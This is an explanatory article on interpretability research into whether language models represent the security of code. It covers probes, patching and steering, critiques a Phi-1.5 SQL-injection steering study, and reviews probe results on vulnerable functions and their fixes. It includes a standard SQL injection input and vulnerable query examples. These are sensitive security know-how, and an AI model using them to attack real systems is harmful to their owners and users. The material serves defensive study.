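# Whether language models represent the security of code, and how such representations could be located

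## What would it mean for a model to represent the security of code?

A language model that writes programs can produce a database query that an attacker can exploit, or one that does the same job safely. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute between input and output, have begun to ask whether anything inside such a model represents that difference. What they find might only track something that correlates with security in their examples, such as a punctuation mark or the word "insecure" in a prompt.

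Models still write vulnerable code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) cites figures from Schreiber and Tippe (2025) that put the share of vulnerable output between 9.8% and 42.1%, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. Yet the strongest models can also find previously unknown flaws in real systems, according to Anthropic reports cited in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026). *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) notes that the most widely used coding agents are closed. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect their internals, and nearly all the evidence comes from smaller open models.

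### An SQL injection and its repair

SQL is the language in which many programs send requests to databases. Suppose that a Python program looks up an item belonging to the current user:

```python
query = f"SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '{user}' AND itemname = '{name}'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The letter f before the quotation mark makes Python paste the values of `user` and `name` into the text. If `name` is "lamp", the database returns that user's lamp. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the reference entry for this flaw from the organisation that maintains the standard list of software weaknesses, gives an input that breaks such a query: `name' OR 'a'='a`. For a user called wiley the condition then becomes:

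```sql
WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'
```

The apostrophe in the input closes the quotation early, and everything after it becomes part of the command. Since 'a' equals 'a' in every row, the query returns all the items in the table, whoever owns them. On some database servers, a different input can end the statement and add a command that deletes the table's contents.

A parameterised query stops the attack:

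```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?", (user, name))
```

The question marks are placeholders. The values travel separately from the command, and the database treats them as data whatever characters they contain.

It is tempting to conclude that the f is the flaw and the question mark is the cure. But if the program takes both values from a fixed list that its author wrote, the pasted query gives an attacker nothing to work with. And a query with a placeholder for the owner and a pasted item name is as open as before. Some Python database libraries use `%s` as their placeholder, and there the safe call and the vulnerable one can be almost identical:

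```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE id = %s", (item_id,))    # safe
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE id = %s" % (item_id,))   # vulnerable
```

In the first line, the comma passes the value to the database library as a separate argument. In the second, the percent sign inserts the value into the query text before the library receives the query. An apostrophe in the input is also weak evidence, because legitimate values can contain one, such as MITRE's example of the surname O'Reilly.

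Bandit, a tool that scans Python source for risky patterns without running it, has the same difficulty. *CWE-89*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), includes sample output in which Bandit flags a query built from strings as possible SQL injection, with medium severity and low confidence. The low confidence seems right because the flagged line contains the pattern, but the pasted value may come from many lines away or from another file.

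So the property is a relation between parts of the program. A query is vulnerable when input that an outsider can influence reaches the command without its special characters being made harmless on the way. To represent this, a model would have to combine where a value came from, what the program did to it, and where it ended up. Sternfeld and colleagues distinguish such input-handling weaknesses, where the code omits a check, from secure-defaults weaknesses, where the problem is one local choice, such as a weak algorithm or an unsafe parameter. A single token comes much closer to showing whether code has a secure-defaults weakness, although even a weak hash function does no harm in a check for accidental file damage.

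### Weakness types and paired data

CWE-89 is one entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of types of flaw. Others that recur in this research are CWE-22 (path traversal), in which a crafted file name lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, and CWE-79 (cross-site scripting), in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser. Individual disclosed vulnerabilities have CVE numbers, and each CVE has one or more CWE labels.

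A set of vulnerable programs and a set of safe ones will differ in subject, author, length and age as well as in security, and a classifier can use any of these differences to tell them apart. Researchers therefore use paired data, in which each vulnerable example is matched with a safe one that is as similar as possible in other respects. One source of pairs is the history of real software, where each repair provides a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Melo and colleagues use 1,618 such pairs of C code in their main dataset, and the two versions in each pair share the author's style and the codebase's conventions.

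The model can also generate the pairs itself. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) drew ten answers to each prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and labelled them with CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known weaknesses. They then paired flagged and unflagged answers to the same prompt, which gave 4,260 pairs. They also built 5,082 pairs in which the vulnerable answer came from a prompt with an added instruction such as "skip input validation". They did not use these for their classifiers or steering directions, because the prompts in each pair differ as well as the code.

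Pairing removes many differences between vulnerable and fixed code, but not the repair itself. If every fixed version contains a placeholder and no vulnerable version does, "has a placeholder" and "is safe" are the same label in that dataset. The labels can also be wrong, since an answer that CodeQL does not flag may still contain a flaw, as Yan and Yao acknowledge.

### What there is to examine inside a model

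Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, write one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

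a′ = a + (the sum of the outputs of the attention heads, given a)

new a = a′ + MLP(a′)

The vector a at a given token and layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Each layer adds to this vector and passes it on, and the running total is called the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token position separately. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then copies over a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. Whether the query above is vulnerable depends on both where `name` got its value and how the program uses it. Those two facts usually appear in different places in the text, so attention heads would have to bring them together. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total, and each of its residual-stream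 vectors contains 4,096 numbers.

### Reading a property from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the language model itself stays fixed. They run the model on labelled code, record a hidden state h for each example, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

probability of "vulnerable" = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then test the probe on code that they kept out of training. Since a program has many tokens, they must also choose which hidden state to use, commonly the one at the last token or an average over all tokens.

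Most of these probes are linear, like the formula, but researchers disagree about whether they should be. A more complex probe might compute the answer itself from scattered information, or memorise its examples, so its success might not show that the model represents the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this concern and the control tasks, which use deliberately meaningless labels, that researchers use to measure memorisation. It also reports the opposite view, that estimating how much information is present requires the most powerful probe available. Both views can be right because they address different questions. If a linear probe fails, that shows only that the property isn't laid out along a straight line at that layer and position.

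The mean-difference direction needs even less machinery. It is the average hidden state for safe code minus the average for vulnerable code:

v = mean(h for safe code) − mean(h for vulnerable code)

Some researchers, including Melo and colleagues, subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign. The dot product h · v of a new hidden state h and the direction v gives a single score for how far the state lies towards the safe side.

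Both methods yield scores, and there are two common ways to grade them. Take three programs, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version, with these scores for "vulnerable":

| Program | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The pair-ranking rate is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version scores above its own fixed version. Here it is 3 out of 3 (100%), compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares every vulnerable example with every safe one, including those from other programs. Vulnerable A scores above all three fixed versions, vulnerable B above two and vulnerable C above one, so the AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. No threshold sorts all six versions correctly, because any threshold low enough to catch vulnerable C also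 flags the fixed versions of A and B.

A method can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor detector, because ranking uses both versions of a function, while a reviewer of an unfamiliar function has only one. Wiryadi calls the pair-ranking rate the paired win-rate. Melo and colleagues call it per-pair alignment, the fraction of unseen pairs whose difference (vulnerable state minus fixed state) points along the vulnerable direction.

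Probes and mean differences find only what somebody has labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), rebuilt h = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training a classic sparse autoencoder minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the features, which keeps most features at zero. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features per layer for Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. People name a feature after inspecting the texts that activate it, so a feature named "SQL injection" still needs the same checks as a probe.

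### Changing hidden states to see what depends on them

In activation patching, an experimenter copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with three runs. In the clean run, the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it continues "The Colosseum is in". The patched run also uses the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information that affects the answer.

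To measure the movement, let D be the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". The patching effect is

(D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

If D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is 4/8, or 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference. For code, a safe and a vulnerable prompt replace the two monuments. Zhang and Nanda found that the method could pick out different components depending on whether they corrupted a prompt with random noise or by swapping in a similar word. They recommend swapping words, since noise can push the model into states that it never enters on ordinary text.

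A knockout sets a component's output to zero. For a pair of programs written to the same prompt, Yan and Yao feed the model each finished text and compute

δ = average log-probability per token of the safe text − the same for the vulnerable text

They then measure δ again with one attention head silenced. If δ falls from 0.10 to 0.04, a change of −0.06, the head had been pushing the output towards the safe version. The same method works on models that classify code. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) silences heads to test whether they are necessary for correct classification. A small effect is hard to interpret, though, because other heads may compensate for the silenced one.

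Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model writes:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. If v points from vulnerable to safe code, a positive α should lower the rate of vulnerable output. Experimenters also have to measure whether the code still works, because the rate of injectable queries would also fall if the model stopped writing usable ones.

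### What the model might be representing

"Code security" covers at least three properties that these methods could pick up. The easiest to find is the type of weakness. Melo and colleagues train some of their probes only on vulnerable code, to distinguish between types such as injection flaws and memory errors. If such a probe succeeds, it shows that hidden states reflect what kind of code is present. This is unsurprising, because code that builds database queries looks quite unlike code that copies bytes between buffers. A probe for weakness type could give a repaired query the same label as the vulnerable one, because both are database code.

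Whether a piece of code is vulnerable is a separate property, and the one a security reviewer cares about. To represent it, a model that reads existing code must have different hidden states for the vulnerable and secure versions of nearly identical code.

A model might also represent the security of code it has not yet written. Sternfeld and colleagues place their probe at the last token of the prompt and train it to predict whether the coming program will be both functional and secure. The model has not written any of the program at that point, so any signal would have to be something like a plan, or a tendency set off by the wording of the prompt. Randomness in choosing tokens limits how accurate such a prediction can be. The same prompt can lead to safe code on one attempt and vulnerable code on the next (which is why Yan and Yao's same-prompt pairs exist), but the hidden state at the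 end of the prompt is the same both times. That state can therefore determine at most the probability that the code will be secure. Sternfeld and colleagues avoid most of this problem in their main experiments by turning the randomness off.

### Three tests for a representation

The least demanding test is whether the security of code can be read from the model's hidden states. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a loose sense of "representation" in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A model is nearly guaranteed to represent security in this sense, because the program's text is its input and whatever follows from the text is present in some form from the first layer on. A successful linear probe also shows that the information is in a convenient format. This is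 weaker evidence than it seems, because probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights, as Belinkov notes.

A harder test is whether the probe detects security itself or a feature that correlates with it. Baker and colleagues give a parallel from neuroscience. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, and correlation alone can't show which of them it represents. A direction that separates pasted queries from parameterised ones could likewise represent safety, the presence of a question mark or the length of the line. To tell these apart, researchers need examples in which the correlation fails, such as a harmless pasted constant and an exploitable query that contains a placeholder. A crossed design provides such examples systematically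 by varying the surface clue and the security independently.

The remaining test is whether the model uses the information the probe finds. A probe is trained after the model and plays no part in the model's computation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) includes a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. This can happen if a hidden unit copies part of the input but every connection leading out of that unit has weight zero.

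Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applied philosophers' debate about what more representation requires to language models, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out three criteria. First, the activations must correlate with the property. Second, removing the information must make the model worse at its task. Third, it must be possible to make the model misrepresent an input that lacks the property, by patching in information from an input that has it. For SQL injection, an experimenter would patch the relevant activations from the vulnerable query into a run on the parameterised one. A model that had classified the parameterised query as safe should then be more likely to classify it as vulnerable.

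A representation can causally affect the security of a model's code while tracking only a feature that accompanies security. Suppose an attention head carries the information "a placeholder appeared earlier" and makes another placeholder more likely. Silencing the head would make the model's queries less safe, and steering along its output might make them safer. The head could have these effects even if the model did not distinguish an attacker's input from a constant. Causal effects can also differ between tasks, since a direction that influences the model's verdict on finished code may have no influence when the model writes its own.

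Some papers describe their results in stronger terms than these distinctions allow. Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that code models are "often aware" of security flaws while generating insecure code. They base this on how closely the hidden states of the generated tokens align with a mean-difference direction. This is a reading result, and it supports talk of awareness only if that direction represents security rather than a property correlated with it.

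## What did a patching experiment on SQL injection in a small model show?

*A Steering Vector for SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Phi-1.5* (2025) used patching and steering to look for an internal representation of SQL injection. It was a small side project by a member of LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety, but it includes enough prompts and outputs for a reader to check the reasoning. Patching pointed to the model's last layers, and steering with a vector taken from the last layer raised the share of safe completions from 0.33 to 0.83. Both measurements could be accurate even if the model represents nothing about security.

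### The model and its prompts

Phi-1.5 is an open Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a model aimed at common-sense reasoning in ordinary language. About 80% of its training tokens came from newly generated text on subjects such as science and daily life, and 20% from the data used to train its predecessor, phi-1. The experiment's author describes Phi-1.5 as trained specifically for coding, on material centred on Python. That description fits phi-1 better, which *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented as a model for code. The two models have the same architecture, but on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, Phi-1.5 scores 34.1% and phi-1 50.6%. The mistake doesn't invalidate the experiment, because Phi-1.5 does write database code, but the model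 is a weaker stand-in for a coding assistant than the description suggests.

Microsoft released Phi-1.5 without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The model simply continues the text it receives, so the wording of the prompts matters a lot in this experiment.

The author wrote some prompts by hand and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce more. Phi-1.5 completed each prompt, and a language model judged whether the completion was safe. The author discarded prompts whose completions did not match their intended label, which left 22 pairs, or 44 prompts. Some prompts contain sample queries followed by a new task, others contain a function name and description that hint at safe or unsafe code, and others contain a series of queries with the last one unfinished.

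The safe prompt printed in the post is of this last kind. It has four complete queries, all with placeholders, followed by the fragment `cursor.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE email =`. The post's vulnerable prompt starts with the comment "Insecure Example" and a sample function that pastes a search term into a query. It ends with `def search_for_customer_insecure(name_query):`, the first line of a function for the model to complete.

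### The patching procedure

For the patching experiment the author took the first 8 pairs and drew up two lists of tokens. The "safe" list contains `?`, `%s` and `, (`. The "unsafe" list contains `'`, `+`, `{`, `}`, `%` and `format`. The score is a margin between the two lists at the point where the prompt ends:

m = mean log-probability of the safe tokens − mean log-probability of the unsafe tokens

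The author ran the safe prompt and stored its hidden states, then ran the vulnerable prompt. In a third run, again on the vulnerable prompt, the author replaced the residual stream at the prompt's last token, after one chosen layer, with the state stored from the safe run. The improvement for that layer is

m(patched run) − m(vulnerable run)

averaged over the 8 pairs. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve, which was highest in the last layers. The author names layers 21 to 23 as those with the largest effect on the tokens that indicate SQL injection.

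### Why the late peak was guaranteed

According to Li and colleagues, Phi-1.5 has 24 layers, so layer 23 is the last if the count starts at 0. In *PatchLens*, which presents a patching tool for people without a technical background, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain that a final step turns the last layer's state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The token after the prompt depends only on the state at the prompt's last position. If an experimenter replaces that state after layer 23 with the one from the safe run, nothing from the vulnerable prompt can affect the next token. The patched run must therefore give the same probabilities as the safe run, for every token and every possible token list.

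Some invented margins show how little the prompts matter. Suppose that the vulnerable SQL prompt has a margin of −3, and that an experimenter patches its last position after layer 23 with states from three other prompts:

| Source of the copied state | Margin in its own run | Margin after the patch | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe SQL prompt | +2 | +2 | 5 |
| "Is it raining" | +4 | +4 | 7 |
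| The start of a pancake recipe | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The question about rain scores highest, because a question mark is a likely next token. By the study's measure, its last-layer state would contribute more to safe code than the state from the safe SQL prompt. On the normalised scale that Zhang and Nanda use, all three patches score exactly 1, which means full restoration.

At the other end of the curve, a patch before the first layer changes nothing if both prompts end in the same token, because the model starts with the same vector at that position in both runs. The improvement therefore has to rise from zero to the full gap between the two runs somewhere between the first and last layers. After a patch at layer 10, attention heads in 13 further layers still read the vulnerable prompt's earlier tokens and can pull the prediction back toward that of the vulnerable run, compared with only one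 layer after a patch at layer 22.

Researchers who patch factual statements have long discounted this effect. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found strong effects at the last token in the last layers of GPT-2 XL and called them "unsurprising". Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found effects in the same place in four models, two of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They expected this result because the model reads out its prediction there.

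Patching a state also copies in the results of earlier computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Copying in the neuron's output is enough to restore "Prize", although the model could not have computed that output without the head. In Phi-1.5, the state after layer 23 likewise contains the sum of what all 24 layers added at that position, so a high value there doesn't mean that layer 23 itself did anything about SQL.

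For locating a signal, the steep part of the curve is a better guide than its maximum. Suppose patches after layers 5, 11, 17 and 23 gave improvements of 0, 1, 4.5 and 5. The maximum is at layer 23, but most of the rise happens between layers 11 and 17, so that is where the last position would have acquired most of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Patching other positions would be more informative. Meng and colleagues added noise to the name in statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored one hidden state at a time, at every layer and every token. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. This result was informative because many layers and several tokens separate that state from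 the output. However, the size of the effect depends on how the input is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs at that token, they found a peak two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words.

The SQL study patched only the last position, so it could not have found such an early site. Patching earlier tokens works best with prompts that line up token by token, like the two `%s` calls above, which differ only in how they pass the value. The two prompts printed in the post do not line up this way. They have different formats, and one ends in the middle of a query while the other ends after a function's opening line.

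In fairness, the author calls the patching result a rough measure, meant only to narrow down where to look for a steering vector.

### What the margin measured

The token lists are also a poor measure of safety. They list `%` as unsafe and `%s` as safe, but if the tokenizer splits `%s` in two, the first piece is the unsafe token `%`. Even as a single token, `%s` appears in both the safe and the vulnerable version of the call shown earlier. The printed safe prompt contains another counterexample, a query that receives its search term as `('%' + name + '%',)`. This is secure because the value is passed separately from the command, yet it uses three of the six "unsafe" tokens.

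The margin also depends on where the prompt stops. A placeholder or an apostrophe is a plausible next token after `WHERE email =`, but after the colon that ends a function's first line, the next token is almost always a line break. The margin there compares tokens that are all unlikely, and it is weak evidence of what query the model would write several tokens later.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out another weakness of such differences. They can grow either because the "right" answer becomes more likely or because the "wrong" one becomes less likely. Suppose the average log-probability is −6 for the safe tokens and −2 for the unsafe ones. If a patch damages the model and lowers the unsafe average to −5 while the safe one stays at −6, the margin improves from −4 to −1, although the safe tokens have not become more likely on average. This can't explain the result after layer 23, where the patched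 run equals the safe run, but it could affect the earlier part of the curve. Reporting the two averages separately would have shown whether it did.

### Copying from the prompt

Even a flawless patching result would only trace the difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, and these prompts differ in much besides security. The printed safe prompt contains five question marks before the unfinished query. Four of them directly follow an equals sign, and the prompt itself ends at an equals sign. To continue with a question mark, the model needs only a general tendency to repeat patterns. Well-known attention heads called induction heads do this in any kind of text, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it.

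The vulnerable prompt contains the word "insecure" four times, counting function names, and a pasted query to imitate. A model that had learned how programmers label bad examples might use the word as a cue, but it could also copy the pasted query.

The author's filter made copying a more likely explanation. It kept the prompts that had led Phi-1.5 to the intended kind of code, so the wording of every prompt in the final set reliably determined the answer. This is a sensible way to get a clear contrast, but it leaves out the cases a crossed design would include, where the wording suggests secure code but the code is vulnerable, or the reverse.

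The model could be both copying and representing security, and the experiment gives no way to tell how much each contributes to the difference.

### The steering vector

For each of layers 20 to 23, the author computed a direction v by subtracting the mean hidden state at the last token of the vulnerable prompts from that of the safe prompts. The author then applied the vectors for layers 21, 22 and 23 while the model completed 18 new prompts in Python, C++, C#, JavaScript and PHP. The author describes multiplying the layer's output by the scaled vector, but almost certainly added the vector instead, which is the usual method. Multiplication would have made strengths 1 and 2 nearly indistinguishable at layer 23, because the model normalises the size of the final state before using it to predict the next token, but the printed results at those strengths are very different.

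Without steering, 0.33 of the completions were safe (6 of 18). Steering with the vector at layer 23 and a strength of 1 raised the rate to 0.83 (about 15 of 18). The author found steering more stable and controllable at this layer than at earlier ones.

Layer 23 is also where the vector can do least. No attention head or MLP comes after it, so no part of the model can use the vector to work out what safe code would require. If W is the matrix that turns the final state into token scores, then, leaving the normalisation aside,

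scores = W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The added term αWv has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and these numbers are the same at every step. In effect, the steering makes some tokens more likely and others less likely throughout generation. The normalisation changes the size of this push from step to step, but not which tokens it favours. Because v is a difference between final states, Wv is roughly the average difference between the next-token scores after the safe prompts and those after the vulnerable ones. If the safe prompts tend to stop where a question mark comes next, v pushes towards question marks.

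The same steering vector could change a query but leave other code unchanged. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose the vector adds 3 to the score of `?` and subtracts 1 from the scores of `'` and `{`. Inside a query, the scores might be 11.5 for `'` and 10 for `?`. Steering changes them to 10.5 and 13, so the model now prefers the placeholder `?`. In a greeting such as "Hello, {}!", the scores might be 14 for `{` and 6 for `?`. Steering changes them to 13 and 9, so the model still prefers `{`.

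The output at double strength looks like the result of too much of this kind of push. Asked to complete a C# function that fetches the employees of a department, the model wrote a query that ends by repeating the fragment "AND?". At strength 1, the model wrote the condition `WHERE Department =?` for the same function, where the unsteered model had pasted in the department's name. But the query also sorts the employees and returns only one of them, and the printed part of the code never passes the department's name to the database. An attacker can't exploit this query, but it doesn't fetch the department's employees as the function should. None of the printed completions at positive strength passes a user's value to a database separately from the command, which is the step that makes a placeholder useful.

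### What the author's checks exclude

The author did several things that a weaker study would have left out, including testing the vector outside Python. The effect in C# rules out the idea that the vector merely favours Python idioms such as `cursor.execute`. It does not rule out a preference for the question mark, which is a placeholder in several languages' database libraries. The C# example slightly supports that explanation, because C# programs that use Microsoft's SQL Server usually mark placeholders with an @ sign and a name, but the steered model wrote a question mark. If it had used the @ form instead, a fixed push towards question marks could not have explained the result.

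The experiment also tested the reversed vector. Given a function called `get_user_safe`, with a description that asks for query parameters, the unsteered model used a placeholder. At a strength of −1, it pasted the name into the query with `format`. This is good evidence against the idea that any disturbance at layer 23 makes code look safer, since a general disturbance would have no reason to produce opposite effects when reversed. However, the same result would be expected if the vector only made particular tokens more or less likely. The reversed vector lowers the probability of `?` and raises that of the apostrophe, the braces and `format`, which all appeared in the output.

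The greeting function tests whether the vector discourages string formatting in general. Its unsteered completion builds the text with braces and `format`, both on the unsafe list, and it came out the same at strengths of 1 and −1. So the vector does not impose a general ban on string formatting, and the model still distinguished a greeting from a database query. But the context alone can account for this, because the usual completion of the greeting may have been so much more likely than the alternatives that the vector could not change it. A function that computes factorials was also unharmed at strength 1, but a small push would not harm that either. Measuring HumanEval scores with and without the vector, as the author suggests, would test for side effects more thoroughly.

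The tests do not include a query that has a placeholder but is insecure, or one that is secure without a placeholder, although one prompt comes close. In that prompt, a function called `debug_raw_query` receives a table name and some user input, and the code stops just after the start of a query built by pasting text together. Databases accept placeholders for values but not for table names. If outsiders can choose the table, a question mark elsewhere in the query doesn't make the query safe, and a representation of security would have to reflect that.

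### The judge and the sample

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the completions using the same instructions that the author had used to filter the original prompts. If those instructions led it to treat a placeholder as a sign of safety, the same error would affect both the vector and its evaluation. The author checked the layer 23 outputs by hand, which makes gross mislabelling in the main result unlikely. However, the grade did not cover whether the code worked. The author told Gemini to ignore syntax mistakes, and found some in both steered and unsteered outputs, so a broken query could count as safe.

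Safe completions rose from 6 out of 18 to 15 out of 18, and luck is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The 95% intervals, by Wilson's method, are about 16% to 56% for 6 and 61% to 94% for 15, so they don't overlap. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the author chose the layer and the strength after trying several and does not report using a separate set of prompts for that choice. Some prompts also made the task easier or harder from the start. For example, a Java prompt that the author calls neutral already contains `prepareStatement`, the call that Java programs use for parameterised queries.

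The author's conclusion, that Phi-1.5 has internal representations that "correlate with" safe or unsafe code, is modest enough to hold despite these limitations. A stronger claim would need a comparison that the study lacks, in which the hidden states are left unchanged while the score of `?` is raised by a fixed amount and the scores of tokens on the unsafe list are lowered. If about 15 out of 18 completions were still safe, the vector would have added nothing beyond a preference for certain tokens.

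## Can a probe tell vulnerable code from its fix?

Probes trained on real security fixes have distinguished vulnerable code from its fix more often than chance. When the same types of weakness appear in training and testing, accuracy reaches 90% on some types. For types absent from training, the best figures for Python are Wiryadi's pair-ranking rates of 61 to 67%. In both cases the probes did better than the same models did when asked directly about the code, although the comparison is less fair than it appears.

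### From many hidden states to one score

A probe needs a single vector for the whole function. The state at the last token contains evidence of a flaw only if attention heads have carried it there, and an average over all tokens dilutes local evidence. If a function has 600 tokens and the flaw shows clearly at 12 of them, those 12 make up 2% of the average. Max pooling avoids this dilution by taking the highest value of each vector component across all tokens. But a longer function has more chances to reach a high value, and repairs often add code, so the probe could detect length instead of security.

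In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. Replacing the learned weights with a plain average lowered accuracy on their validation data by 4.2 percentage points. They infer that the evidence of a vulnerability lies in a few tokens.

Researchers also have to choose a layer, usually by training probes at many layers and keeping the best. If they choose by test score, the best layer's score will be inflated, because one layer in thirty will probably do well by luck. Wiryadi chose by cross-validation within the training data, training on four fifths of the functions, scoring the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth had been scored. The search covered layers, four ways of pooling the tokens, and three penalties on large weights. It selected max pooling, or a variant that uses windows of 16 tokens, for all five models. The selected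 layer ranged from 7 to 21.

The split between training and test data also matters, because a single commit may apply the same repair to ten functions in one project. A random split could put eight of them in the training set and two in the test set, and the probe could then succeed by recognising the project's own escaping function. Wiryadi therefore put all the code from each project in either the training set or the test set.

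### Repairs of unfamiliar weaknesses

The five models were Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 14 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder with 33 billion, Devstral-Small and Llama-3.1-8B. The training pairs came from SVEN, a collection of security repairs that He and Vechev published in 2023. Wiryadi used its Python functions for four weakness types: SQL injection, path traversal, cross-site scripting and command injection (CWE-78), in which an attacker's input becomes part of an operating-system command. Wiryadi trained one linear probe per model to cover all four types.

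On 152 functions from projects outside the training set, the probes had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, they labelled 72 to 77% of the functions correctly, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were correct for 49 to 52%. The probes for Devstral and Llama both had an AUROC of about 0.85 in cross-validation but 0.77 and 0.79 on the new projects, so cross-validation alone would have overstated their performance on unfamiliar code.

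The harder test used PatchEval, a dataset of disclosed vulnerabilities and their repairs. Wiryadi selected the 234 Python CVEs whose CWE labels did not overlap with the four training types. In 147 of them, the repair changed a single function, so the probe could score that function before and after. Depending on the model, the probe scored the vulnerable version higher in 61 to 67% of these pairs and the repaired version higher in the rest. Every 95% interval for the vulnerable version's share lay above 50%.

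Probes for some models did better on familiar types of vulnerability. On 169 other CVEs that shared at least one label with the training data, the rates were 65 to 80%. The fairest comparison is with all 234 unfamiliar CVEs, because both sets include repairs that touch several functions. The two Qwen probes did about 10 points worse on the unfamiliar CVEs, the DeepSeek and Devstral probes did 2 to 3 points worse, and the Llama probe did no worse. So the Qwen probes seem to have learned something specific to the training types as well as something more general. However, "unfamiliar" only means that the CWE numbers differ. CWE-77, command injection in general, is the parent category of CWE-78, so a filter on exact numbers would count CWE-77 as unfamiliar even if the training data included CWE-78.

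### Asking the same models

Wiryadi also asked each model whether the function contained a vulnerability. The prompt was a plain question, a question with worked examples from other weakness types, or a request for step-by-step reasoning before the answer (chain of thought). The model's probability of "yes" relative to "no" then served as a score, so that it could rank the two versions in the same way as the probe. These are the pair-ranking rates in per cent on the 147 pairs:

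| Method | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | DeepSeek | Devstral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 61.2 | 66.2 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Plain question | 43.8 | 49.0 | 33.6 | 48.6 | 50.3 |
| Question with examples | 44.5 | 56.5 | 35.4 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Chain of thought | 57.8 | 55.5 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 56.2 |

Every model did better with chain of thought than with the plain question. The probe still scored 3 to 16 points higher than chain of thought, but the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. For the other four models, 147 pairs are too few to show that the probe is better.

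DeepSeek-Coder's 33.6% is too far below 50% to be luck, even allowing for the 16% of functions on which the model gave no verdict with the plain question. Its "yes" probability was usually higher for the repaired version, so it did carry information about which version was which. Reversing the score would give about 66%, more than the probe achieved, and a few labelled pairs would have been enough to show that it needed reversing. One possible explanation is that repaired code contains more security-related vocabulary, which makes "yes" more likely when the question is about vulnerabilities.

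The models' written answers were much less useful than their probabilities. The verdict was the same for both versions in 72 to 97% of the pairs, and correct for both in only 1 to 13%. The verdicts can match even when the probabilities differ, since a model that gives "yes" a probability of 81% for the vulnerable version and 78% for the fix will normally write "yes" both times.

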